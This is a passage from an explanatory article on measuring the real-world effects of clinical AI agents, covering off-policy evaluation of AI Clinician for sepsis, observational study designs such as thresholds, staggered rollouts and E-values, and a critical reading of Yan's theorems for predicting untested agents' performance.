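where sₜ is the patient's state at step t, aₜ is the treatment given, π is the policy's probability of choosing that treatment in that state, and b is the doctors' probability. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the results.

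Suppose there is a single decision, and doctors give a drug to 20% of the patients in a given state, while the policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each untreated patient gets a weight of zero. The weighted estimate is sound if the two groups were otherwise alike. But suppose the drug does nothing, and doctors gave it to patients who looked stronger in ways the record does not show. If 10% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients die, mortality under the policy would be 18%, but the weighted estimate is 10%.

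For patients in hospitals that had supplied no training data, the median estimated value was 84.5 for AI Clinician's policy and 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. A value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of these patients would die under the policy, whereas 16.4% died in hospital. Halving deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary, since the developers note that attempts to reduce them with new treatments had failed for over a decade.

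Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explained in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how such estimates can mislead. The group included three of AI Clinician's developers and trained a similar policy on the same American database.

One problem is that very few patients' histories match the policy. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with it at each step, only one patient in 8,192 would match for all 13 steps of an average stay. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had any weight, and their stays averaged 3.7 steps. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often do matched only 167 patients. AI Clinician's developers softened this problem by assuming that the policy would choose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time. Every patient then has some weight, but a single departure from the policy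 typically cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. The problem persists in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, which reports effective sample sizes of 3 out of 2,531 patients and 8 out of 274.

The patients whose treatment matches the policy can also be unusual. Under one method that Gottesman and colleagues tried, the best policy was never to treat anyone, because the only patients who matched it were those too well to need the drugs. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied to critics that this bias could not explain their result, since AI Clinician recommends blood-pressure drugs more often than doctors gave them. That answers the specific objection well, but it does not rule out other unrecorded differences between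 patients who matched the policy and those who did not. They also reported that more than 5% of patients had received the treatment AI Clinician prefers in 513 of the 750 states, which leaves 237 states where 5% or fewer had.

The finding that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched AI Clinician's is weaker evidence than it seems. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended dose for their own policy, and got a similar U-shaped curve. They got the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, and for blood-pressure drugs the curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph, so the patients whose doses were near the recommendation were mostly those who had needed little treatment.

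Better statistical methods cannot supply the missing information about severity. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that these methods assume there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which off-policy estimates could be too optimistic. They used a sepsis simulator, so the true result of every policy was known.

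The developers have since begun to test AI Clinician prospectively. According to Veeva's study listing, *AI Clinician XP2*, the team first ran it in "shadow mode", showing its output to off-duty clinicians, and then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four British intensive-care units. The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), describes an observational study of 64 participants, which is too small to measure an effect on mortality. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but the entry was last updated that February, and the team does not seem to have published results.

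Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) report a more informative test of a similar system in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They first used importance weighting on data from 6,928 patients, and estimated that the value of their system's policy was 2.97 points higher than that of the doctors' treatment (interval 1.22 to 4.61). However, the policy's advantage was significantly smaller in two kinds of complex case, and may have been negative. They then asked 228 critical-care physicians to choose treatments for written descriptions of complex cases, and randomised the form of the advice.

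| Condition | Share of choices that experts rated optimal |
|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |
| Always following the one recommended treatment | 31.8% |

No form of advice led to significantly different results from no advice. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it, often by choosing a treatment close to the one suggested. Even an unbiased off-policy estimate would miss this, because it measures what would happen if doctors always followed the policy, while the hospital wants to know the effect of providing the advice.

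### Five alternatives to the coin toss

| Design | What must be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | The records contain every common cause, and similar patients appear both with and without the agent | Ask doctors why they treated two similar patients differently |
| Alert threshold | Nothing except the alert changes at the threshold | Compare patients just above and just below it on age, illness and earlier care |
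| Staggered rollout | Without the agent, mortality would have changed equally on all wards | Compare trends before any ward had the agent |
| Random encouragement | Encouragement affects mortality only by changing use of the agent | Compare encouraged and other doctors when the agent is down |
| Negative control | The hidden causes affect the control outcome, but the agent cannot | Try several control outcomes |

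**Adjustment** compares patients or wards whose recorded causes are the same, and averages the differences in outcome. TREWS is a sepsis alert at five sites affiliated with Johns Hopkins Medicine. Scientific American reports that staff used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters, with results that suggest earlier diagnosis and lower mortality. The mortality analysis compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time, and adjusted for recorded severity. But staff on a calm, well-run ward may both confirm alerts sooner and give better care, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the records capture such differences.

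Doctors may be able to point out common causes that the records miss. They would struggle to list every unrecorded reason for a treatment, so Plečko and colleagues suggest showing them pairs of patients, one treated and one not. The two patients have the same recorded causes, or the treated one looks *less* ill on every recorded measure. To explain why only that patient was treated, the doctor has to mention something outside the record. The hospital could do this with pairs in which a doctor consulted the agent about only one patient. So far, Plečko and colleagues have tested the method only in a proof of concept, using clinical notes in place of the doctors' knowledge.

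An alert threshold can create something close to a small trial. Suppose the agent warns doctors about patients with a risk score of 80 or more. Patients who score 79 and 80 are nearly the same, but only those at 80 get the warning. Suppose also that mortality without a warning is 12% at a score of 80 and rises by 0.2 percentage points per point of score, and that the warning lowers mortality by 1.5 percentage points. Patients who score 75 to 79 then have an average mortality of 11.4%, and those who score 80 to 84 have 10.9%. Comparing these averages understates the benefit, at 0.5 percentage points, because the second group is sicker. The analyst should fit a line on each side of the threshold and measure the gap at 80, where the lines reach 12% and 10.5%.

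The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold. It fails if something else happens at 80, such as an automatic transfer to intensive care, or if staff can adjust a score to reach the threshold. An unusually large number of patients scoring exactly 80 would suggest such adjustments. The hospital must also keep the scores of patients who got no alert, which some software may not store.

**A staggered rollout** lets the analyst compare changes over time, even if managers chose which wards went first. If mortality falls from 10% to 8.5% on wards that adopt the agent, and from 12% to 11.5% on wards that have not yet done so, the estimated effect is

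(8.5 − 10) − (11.5 − 12) = −1 percentage point

Lasting differences between the wards cancel out, but differences in trend can still bias the estimate. If wards adopted the agent because they had just had an unusually bad year, their mortality would probably have fallen anyway, and the estimate would wrongly include that fall in the agent's effect.

Wards that already have the agent make poor comparisons for wards that are just adopting it. Suppose the agent makes mortality one point lower than it would otherwise be in a ward's first year and two points lower in its second, as doctors get used to it. If the late wards adopt it a year after the early ones, mortality falls by one point that year in both groups, so comparing them suggests that the agent has no effect. The analyst should compare new adopters only with wards that don't yet have the agent.

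**Random encouragement** is useful when the agent is available to everybody. The hospital could send reminders about the agent to a random half of its doctors. Suppose those doctors use it for 60% of their patients and the others for 20%, and mortality is 9.6% and 10%. The estimated effect of use is

(9.6 − 10) / (0.6 − 0.2) = −1 percentage point

Statisticians call the reminder an instrument. It lets us estimate the agent's effect on patients whose doctors used the agent *because* of the reminder, provided that no doctor responded by using it less. The estimate does not measure the effect on patients whose doctors would use the agent regardless, or never.

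Dividing by 0.4 also magnifies errors. If the reminder comes with a training session that lowers mortality by 0.2 points on its own, the estimate becomes −0.6 / 0.4 = −1.5, so a reminder without training is better. The estimate is also less precise, because the trial has to detect a mortality difference of 0.4 points, which would take about 87,000 patients in each group even if all doctors were alike. An unplanned outage could serve as an instrument too, but only if it did not take down the laboratory system as well.

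**Negative controls** mainly reveal bias, but they can sometimes correct it. In the hospital where half the wards have the agent, mortality is 8% on those wards and 12% on the others. Suppose that 0.8% of patients on the agent wards die within an hour of admission, too soon for the agent to matter, compared with 1% on the others. Early mortality on the agent wards is then 80% of that on the other wards. If hidden causes lower later mortality in the same proportion, mortality on the agent wards would have been about 80% of 12%, or 9.6%, without the agent. The agent's estimated effect is therefore −1.6 percentage points instead of −4. Assuming the same proportion is a strong assumption, and if the hidden causes don't affect the control outcome, it won't reveal the bias in the main estimate, however large.

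### Reporting the doubt that remains

Whatever design the analyst uses, a report should show how the answer depends on the assumptions. For the same wards, with 8% and 12% mortality, the possible effects are:

| Assumption | Agent's average effect on mortality |
|---|---|
| None | Between −52 and +48 points |
| Mortality would be between 4% and 20% on either group of wards, with or without the agent | Between −10 and +6 points |
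| The same, and the agent wards' better training does not raise mortality | Between −4 and +6 points |
| No hidden common cause | −4 points |

These ranges ignore chance variation, which would widen them. The table still shows which assumption produces the figure the vendor prefers, and that every range except the last includes possible harm.

A further question is how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the whole difference. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, gives an answer. Mortality is 12/8 = 1.5 times as high without the agent, so

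E = 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.37

Suppose the hidden cause is short staffing. If it were 2.37 times as common on wards without the agent, and multiplied mortality by 2.37, it could be just enough to explain the difference in mortality. For example, all the wards without the agent might be short-staffed, compared with 42% of the wards with it. If mortality were 12% on short-staffed wards and 5.1% on the rest, it would be 12% on the wards without the agent and about 8% on the wards with it, even if the agent did nothing.

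A cause can be weaker in one respect if it is stronger in the other. If it is *p* times as common without the agent and multiplies mortality by *q*, the largest ratio it can produce is

pq / (p + q − 1)

With *p* = 5, *q* need only be about 1.7. If the cause never occurs on the agent wards, *p* is infinite and a *q* of 1.5 is enough, which is why the agent in the two-worlds example could be harmful without the data showing it. In the first staffing example, by contrast, short staffing was four times as common on wards without the agent and raised mortality from 6% to 10%. That difference in staffing alone would make mortality 1.35 times as high on the wards without the agent, so it could not explain a ratio of 1.5.

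The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. If the interval for the ratio runs from 1.1 to 2, this E-value is only about 1.43. Neither E-value accounts for selection bias or errors in recording deaths.

Whether 2.37 is large depends on the hospital. Analysts often judge this by treating a measured cause as hidden and measuring how strongly it would confound the estimate. In his bachelor's thesis, *Leave-Multiple-Out Informal Benchmarking*, Borodjiev (2026) tested a related procedure on simulated data with ten measured causes. As he hid more of them at once, the maximum possible confounding kept rising, but the confounding he measured levelled off and then fell. Few people in a sample have extreme values of many causes at once, so this comparison can understate the confounding that several hidden causes could produce together.

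### One Windows feature, randomised and self-chosen

To learn how well adjustment works, researchers need to compare its estimates with the results of experiments. Such comparisons have had mixed results since LaLonde's 1986 study of a job-training programme. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) offers an unusually close comparison. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of one sample of computers. In a second, very similar sample, users could turn it on themselves, and 4.5% had done so. These users tended to use their computers more than the rest.

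The researchers estimated the feature's effect on two measures of performance. For the general measure, five methods of adjustment gave intervals that included the experimental result, but this agreement depended on how the researchers did the analysis. They first removed the 32% of computers whose users were too likely or too unlikely to adopt the feature for a fair comparison. They also tuned the models that predicted adoption and performance. With the worst-fitting models, adjustment did no better than the raw difference between adopters and others.

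No method correctly estimated the effect on the measure that the feature was designed to change. The best estimate was a 54% fall in the probability of the outcome, but the true fall was 43%. The estimate easily passed a common sensitivity test, because a hidden cause as strong as the strongest measured one could not have reduced the effect to zero. The effect was real, but the test did not show that the estimate was about a quarter too large. A better clue was that the recorded characteristics explained almost none of the variation in this outcome, compared with nearly 13% for the general measure. Young and Dillon recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the smallest effect that would justify the cost, which is more useful for an agent as expensive as ten nurses.

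In both cases, even the raw comparison gave the right direction for the effect, but a hospital cannot count on that. The prospect of poor performance probably gave Windows users little reason to switch on a feature, whereas doctors ventilate patients because they are in danger. That may be why ventilation still looked harmful in the intensive-care records after adjustment.

### A small experiment, a large log and replay

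A hospital that can randomise a few cases but not thousands may be able to combine those cases with its logs. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study how to do this for language models. They use three sources: a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a simulator that replays each model on stored inputs.

```
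   U -----------------+
   |                  |
   v                  v
   A ------> M -----> Y
(model)  (output)  (result)
```

U is everything unrecorded about the user, such as skill or taste. The stored context X, which includes the prompt and any documents, can affect the choice of model, the output M and the result. U affects both the choice of model and the result, so it confounds the relationship between them in the logged data. But U does not directly affect M, and the model affects the result only through M.

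Theorem 1 states that the value of model *a* in context *x* is

q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying *a* on *x*

where r(x, m) is the average result in the experiment for context *x* and output *m*. Averaging q over contexts gives the model's overall value. The theorem requires the following:

- The experiment assigns models at random.
- Replay produces the same mix of outputs as real use, and only kinds of output that the experiment also covered.
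- A given output, context and user lead to the same results in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
- Once the context and the model are fixed, the output does not depend on anything unrecorded about the user.
- The experiment's contexts are typical of the ones the hospital cares about.

Suppose two models summarise patients' records, and the result is whether the doctor spots the main problem. In the experiment, doctors spot it 90% of the time with a full summary and 60% with a brief one. On replay, model A writes a full summary for 70% of records and model B for 40%. Their values are

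A: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 60% = 81%

B: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%

Now suppose that in the log, doctors who know their patients well tend to choose B. Brief summaries then seem to work 85% of the time, because those doctors read most of them. Scoring the replayed outputs with the log would give A 88.5% and B 87%, shrinking a nine-point gap to 1.5 points. More log entries would not correct this, so the log does not help identify the effect.

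The log can still reduce random error once the experiment identifies the effect. An analyst can use the log to learn which features of a summary tend to matter, or start from the log's predictions and use the experiment to correct them. Replay can also reduce random error. Comparing the randomised groups is enough to identify the effect for models in the experiment, but replay lets each scored output inform the estimate for every model that might have written it.

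Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the log on news summaries from 20 models, and measured how far each method's recommended model fell short of the best one. No method was best in every setting. With 2,000 log entries and only 20 randomised results, using the experiment alone gave a shortfall of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for a method that pooled both sources. With 200 randomised results, the experiment alone did slightly better, at 0.0121. Using the log alone also gave a shortfall of 0.0128, so confounding seems to have had little effect in this test. However, they built both the log and the experiment by resampling the same stored summaries, and real logs could be much more misleading.

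The theorem covers a model that reads an input once and answers once. The hospital's agent works over several rounds, and its later outputs depend on what the doctor does in between. A skilled doctor may question a doubtful suggestion and get a better one, so U now affects M, which violates the fourth assumption. Replay also fails, because if a new agent requests a different blood test, the stored record has no result for it, and the doctor's stored replies answer the earlier agent's questions. Randomising whole episodes of care between agents would still give a valid comparison, but the hospital could no longer rely on this theorem to supplement a small trial with replay and logs.

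## Predicting the effects of agents that were never deployed

The trials described so far each tested one agent or a handful, but a vendor can build far more. Five models, ten sets of instructions, eight combinations of tools and five alert thresholds would make 2,000 agents. A trial must randomise about 27,000 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, so testing every agent separately would take about 54 million patients. If an agent's numerical weights can vary too, the number of possible agents is infinite.

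Yan wrote his paper mainly to address this problem, and his argument against existing benchmarks is only an appendix. He proposes randomising a sample of the possible agents and using the results to predict how the others would perform. The idea is sensible, but his theorem about comparing agents is stated too strongly, and the agents in his experiments never affected a patient.

### How the method works

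The method has five steps.

1. Define a pool of possible agents and draw some of them at random.
2. Deploy each one and record the metric, along with conditions beforehand, such as a ward's staffing and case mix.
3. Describe each agent in numbers (its weights, for example) and add its scores on quick tests, which Yan calls proxy metrics.
4. Use some of these agents to train an "evaluation model" that predicts the metric from the agent's description and the conditions.
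5. Compare the predictions with the metric for the remaining agents, and calculate an upper limit on the average error across the whole pool.

If the limit is low enough, a developer can use the predictions instead of further trials. Because a random draw decides which agent goes where, staffing and training cannot confound the results. If the quick tests are benchmarks, the model in effect estimates how well their scores work as surrogates for the metric.

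In symbols, the metric is m = f(c, s, e), where s is the agent, c is the recorded conditions and e is everything unrecorded. The evaluation model's prediction is f̂(c, s). Yan scales the error to lie between 0 and 1. His Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − σ,

E_gen < E_emp + √[ln(1/σ) / 2n]

where E_emp is the average error in *n* test measurements and E_gen is the average error over the whole pool. This is an application of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, and it is sound if the errors are independent and come from the same distribution. The evaluator must also choose the model before looking at the test errors. Someone who tries seven models and keeps the one that does best on the test should replace ln(1/σ) with ln(7/σ). With 400 measurements and 95% confidence, that raises the margin from 0.061 to 0.079.

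Theorem 4 concerns the difference between two agents, which is what a buyer wants to know. For *any* two agents in the pool, Yan states that the mean squared error of the predicted difference satisfies

E_gen(Δf̂) < 2 × { E_emp + √[ln(1/σ) / 2n] }

again with probability at least 1 − σ. The theorem assumes the following:

- The evaluator draws agents independently and at random from the same pool.
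- The prediction errors are independent and identically distributed.
- The predictions are unbiased, so the errors average zero.

Yan says that the method does not need positivity, which would require testing every agent. Instead, the evaluation model predicts the results of untested agents on the assumption that similar agents get similar results. He also says that the method does not need to rule out interference, as long as the errors are independent. But interference between wards would probably make the errors dependent.

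### Errors that two agents share

Let ε_a and ε_b be the prediction errors for agents *a* and *b*. The squared error in the predicted difference averages

E[(ε_a − ε_b)²] = E[ε_a²] + E[ε_b²] − 2E[ε_a ε_b]

Yan sets the last term to zero, arguing that the two errors are independent and each averages zero. However, the comparison is between two agents under the same conditions, so both errors depend on the same c and e. Drawing the agents at random makes the choice of agent independent of the conditions but does not make their errors independent of each other.

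Suppose agent A suits experienced doctors and agent B suits new ones, and the hospital has not recorded which wards have experienced doctors. The evaluation model predicts that doctors will make the right decision 70% of the time with either agent. On half the wards, they actually do so 80% of the time with A and 60% with B, and on the other half these rates are reversed. Each prediction is right on average but off by 10 points on every ward, so its mean squared error is 100. The predicted difference between the agents is zero, but the true difference is 20 points on every ward, so the mean squared error of the predicted difference is 400. This is four times the error for each agent, whereas the theorem's limit is twice.

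In the worst case the factor is 4, because (x − y)² is never more than 2x² + 2y². Theorem 4 therefore needs a factor of 4 instead of 2 unless we assume that the last term is zero. Theorem 3, which applies when the evaluator has tested both agents many times, needs the same correction.

The factor of 2 does hold on average for two agents drawn independently from the pool. Averaged over all such pairs, the last term becomes

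E[ε_a ε_b] = E[ε̄(c, e)²] ≥ 0

where ε̄(c, e) is the average error over all agents in the same circumstances. Subtracting a term that is never negative can only lower the total. This argument does not even need unbiased predictions.

Shared errors can also make a comparison more accurate. If a flu outbreak makes mortality three points higher than predicted with both agents, the predicted difference is still right. If the prediction is two points too high for one agent and two points too low for the other, the predicted difference is wrong by four points. A developer who wants to compare agents should therefore test the evaluation model on differences as well as on single agents.

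### An average over agents does not protect every pair

A more serious problem is the claim that the bound holds for any two agents. The proof replaces each agent's average error with the average error for the whole pool, but some agents may be much harder to predict than others.

Suppose every agent in the pool succeeds at exactly half of its tasks. The evaluation model predicts this correctly for 99% of agents, but predicts 100% success for another 0.5% and no success for the remaining 0.5%. These errors cancel out, so the predictions are unbiased across the pool. The mean squared error is

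0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025

or 5 percentage points after taking the square root. With unlimited test data, Theorem 4 would limit the mean squared error of any difference to 0.005, or about 7 points. But the predicted difference between a badly predicted agent and a normal one is wrong by 50 points. Between two badly predicted agents it can be wrong by 100. The average over randomly drawn pairs is still 0.005, because about 98% of them contain no badly predicted agent.

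Developers do not choose agents at random, however. If they rank 1,000 agents from this pool by predicted success, about five will have a prediction of 100% and take the top places. A fault that affects one agent in 200 would then affect every agent on the shortlist.

A stronger reading of "unbiased" would exclude this example by requiring the predictions to be right on average for each agent. The predicted difference between any two agents would then also be right on average, and the hospital would know the average effect without Theorem 4. But this requirement assumes most of what the hospital wanted to learn, and it is hard to check for an agent that nobody has deployed.

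### How many measurements the bound needs

With 400 test measurements, 95% confidence and no observed error at all, Theorem 4 gives

2 × √[ln(20) / 800] ≈ 0.122

This limits the squared error. The square root of that limit is 0.35, so the predicted difference between two agents could typically be wrong by up to 35 percentage points. The hospital hopes to detect a difference of one point. Halving the 35-point limit would take 16 times as many measurements, and reducing it to one point would take about 600 million measurements.

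Much of this is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when errors are small. A simple argument gives a tighter bound if the observed errors are all zero. No error can exceed 1, so if the mean error over the pool is μ, at least a fraction μ of agents have some error. The chance of drawing 400 agents with none is then at most (1 − μ)⁴⁰⁰, which is below 5% if μ is more than about 0.0075. The table shows the limit on the typical error of a difference, in percentage points, when the evaluator observes no error.

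| Test measurements | Theorem 4 | With a factor of 4 | Sharper argument, with a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 35 | 49 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 22 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 7.0 | 0.24 |
| 600 million | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.01 |

Under the sharper argument, about 60,000 measurements would be enough to reach one point, rather than 600 million. This is far more practical, but it still requires 60,000 agents, and the limit applies only to randomly drawn pairs.

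### Results in twelve settings

Yan tested the method in 12 settings. Four used data from randomised experiments: the kidney-injury alert trial described earlier, a later trial of alerts about medicines for patients with kidney injury, a rehabilitation programme for people recovering from Covid-19, and a new way of teaching calculus. Others used simulations of a power grid, a nuclear reactor, the climate, a robot arm and particle collisions, or sales data from insurance and advertising. The twelfth was trading on the Chinese stock market.

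In each of the first 11 settings, he drew 2,000 agents, trained the evaluation model on 1,600 and tested it on the other 400. He repeated this 30 times. The model predicted an agent's accuracy on 20% of the records from the agent's weights and its scores on the other 80%. He compared these predictions with simply using the agent's score on the other 80% as the forecast. Linear regression, his best method, reduced the error by the following amounts.

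| Measure of the agent's accuracy | Reduction in the error of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Typical size of its errors (RMSE) | 94.7% to 99.0% |
| Share of variation it explains (R²) | 81.7% to 95.5% |
| Chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one (ROC-AUC) | 24.1% to 77.0% |
| Share of cases it classifies correctly | 39.2% to 89.5% |

Some of these reductions are large only in relative terms. For the kidney alert data, the simple forecast of ROC-AUC was already good. Its typical error was 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the evaluation model reduced that to 0.014. With 400 test agents, this improvement lowers the limit guaranteed by Theorem 4 only from 35.1 points to 35.0.

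The design probably also exaggerates the benefit. The 400 test agents were scored on the same records as the 1,600 training agents, so the model could learn the peculiarities of those records. The clearest case is the rehabilitation trial, which had 104 patients and the 99.0% reduction. Its scored 20% contained about 21 people, and the model could learn a good deal about them from the results of 1,600 agents. A deployed agent would encounter new patients, so a fairer test would score the 400 agents on people whose records were not used to train the evaluation model.

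Sharing records also makes the errors less independent than the theorems require. Yan lists 472,880 test samples for the kidney alert data, which is 400 agents times the roughly 1,180 patients in the scored 20%. But ROC-AUC is one number per agent, so each run gives only 400 errors.

Yan checked his assumptions by testing whether the errors averaged zero and whether random subsets of them had the same distribution. He concludes that only two of the seven types of evaluation model showed obvious violations, though he notes that such checks can refute the assumptions but not prove them. The results for linear regression are less reassuring. Unbiased predictions should pass a test at the usual 5% level about 95% of the time. In the calculus setting, the linear regression predictions passed in 43% of runs for one measure and 33% for the other. In the four other settings with numerical outcomes,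 they passed in 77% to 90%.

The checks also test for bias across the whole pool or in random subsets, which mix all kinds of agent, so they would probably miss a model whose predictions are too high for one kind of agent and too low for another. Grouping the errors by agent type or predicted score would be a better check.

In the trading setting, the evaluation model predicted each agent's return over ten trading days. Yan reports that it reduced the error by 89.4% compared with using the previous ten days' return as the prediction, but his figures (3.067 and 0.527) imply 82.8%. The model's predictions failed the checks for bias and for identical distributions in all five runs, so he accepts that Theorem 4 cannot provide a bound in this setting. His results tables also list the same R² errors, to five decimal places, for the calculus and robot-arm settings with all seven types of evaluation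 model. At least one of these columns is presumably a copying mistake, though this does not affect the main pattern.

### What the agents did

Half of Yan's "mini agents" were linear or logistic regressions, and the other half were neural networks with a hidden layer of at most eight units. He drew their weights at random from a normal distribution and did not train them. They had no tools and no steps to carry out, and hardly any would be worth deploying.

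In the kidney alert setting, each agent was given a patient's record and whether the trial had assigned that patient an alert, and it predicted whether the patient would die. It was scored on the accuracy of its predictions. The agents advised nobody, so even one that predicted every death correctly would not have prevented any. The trial had randomised the alert, which was only one of the agents' inputs, and every patient's treatment was over before the agents existed.

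Yan lists collecting outcomes such as mortality for randomly deployed agents as future work, and says that systems as large as language models need further investigation. To support using accuracy in the meantime, he cites research in which accuracy on data from randomised experiments correlated with performance after randomised deployment.

His comparison of speed depends on the same substitution. He reports that his method is 1,000 to 10 million times faster than experiments or simulations, and compares its 0.176 seconds of computing with the kidney trial's 20 months. But the trial measured how many patients died with and without the alert, while his method predicted an accuracy score that anyone with the data could calculate directly.

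### What the idea would need

To predict effects on mortality, somebody would have to deploy a sample of agents at random and count deaths. The metric would have to be a death rate over many patients, because individual deaths are too hard to predict. At 10% mortality, even a perfect model of each patient's risk has a mean squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the limit in Theorem 4 could not fall below 0.18, or 42 points. Trying each agent on 900 patients would reduce the random error in its death rate to about one percentage point, but testing 400 agents would then take 360,000 patients. Existing trials are too few to provide this data. Yan searched the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in January 2025 and found only seven completed randomised trials of AI-based care with posted results, three of which had a statistically significant main result.

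The pool would also have to contain agents that are safe enough to use, including the kind the hospital might buy. No hospital could give patients an agent with random weights. A more realistic pool would consist of different combinations of approved models, instructions and tools, like the 2,000 agents at the start of this section. The analyst could then estimate the effect of each component and predict the results of untried combinations. Suppose doctors make the right decision 50% of the time with a basic agent, 56% with a better model, and 58% with the basic agent plus a drug database. If the effects add up, doctors would reach 64% with both improvements. If the database mostly duplicates information already in the better model, they might reach only 58%. The analyst could check how often adding the effects gives a wrong prediction by leaving some combinations out of the training data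 and predicting their results.

Arena's Agent Mode could test such combinations if it randomised more than the main model and recorded what happened after each session.

*Zero-shot causal learning* (2023) introduces CaML, a method that predicts how a new intervention will affect a particular person. CaML learns from the effects of past interventions and their attributes, such as the properties of a drug. It also predicted the effects of combinations after training only on single interventions. An agent's components could serve as its attributes, but CaML would still need data on many deployed agents.

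### Later attempts to predict agents' performance

Most research on predicting agents' performance aims to save computing costs. In *GNNs as Predictors of Agentic Workflow Performances*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2025) represent a workflow, meaning a group of cooperating agents, as a graph. Each node is an agent with its instructions, and each arrow shows which agent receives its output. Their neural network uses the graph and a task description to predict whether the workflow will succeed, without running it. To train and test such predictors, they assembled 600,000 pairs of a workflow and a task, with labels from actual runs on coding, mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

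*Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) adds the workflow's code and the full text of its instructions to the graph. It describes two obstacles that would also affect a hospital: agents differ in so many ways that it is hard to represent them all with one model, and training results are scarce because each one requires a full run. The predictor therefore learns first from workflows without results, and then from a smaller number with results. It improved accuracy by up to 6.9% over other predictors. Both projects predict success on benchmark tasks, so even a perfect predictor would only replace running the benchmark. That is still useful to a developer searching through thousands of designs, who can run the most promising ones to check.

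The most impressive predictions so far are about people's preferences. In the summer of 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a new model's place on its leaderboards before people have voted on it. AutoEval uses a reward model, trained on millions of earlier votes, to choose between the new model's answers and other models' answers in place of human voters. Arena trained one version on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The predicted ranking correlated with the ranking from people's votes at above 0.98. When two models' true scores differed by more than 10 points, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time.

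This is a stronger test than a random split of agents, because a buyer also wants to know about models that did not exist when the data were collected. Arena can keep checking the predictions because it replaces them with real votes as they arrive. But AutoEval needs the new model's answers, and it predicts which answer people will prefer. Millions of people have voted on such preferences directly, whereas no comparable record links agents to deaths.

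Conformal prediction is a better way to state the uncertainty. It uses the errors on test agents to put a margin around the next prediction. With 400 test agents, the evaluator sorts the absolute errors and takes the 381st smallest. If that error is three points, a range of three points either side of the prediction will contain the result for a new agent from the same pool at least 95% of the time, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure. The predictions don't have to be unbiased, and a three-point margin is much more useful than one of 35 points. Like Theorem 1, however, the method gives no guarantee for a particular agent, and a new release may not resemble the old pool. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu) used a version that adapts to recent errors, and its intervals widened by 35% after new agents came out, then narrowed again.

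A small number of real results can also correct a biased predictor. *AutoEval Done Right*, which is separate from Arena's system, combines many AI labels with a few human ones and uses the human labels to estimate and remove the bias in the AI labels. The hospital could do something similar by trying a new agent on a random sample of patients and comparing their mortality with the prediction. With 900 patients, however, it could reliably detect only errors of about three percentage points or more, which is three times the benefit it hopes to find.
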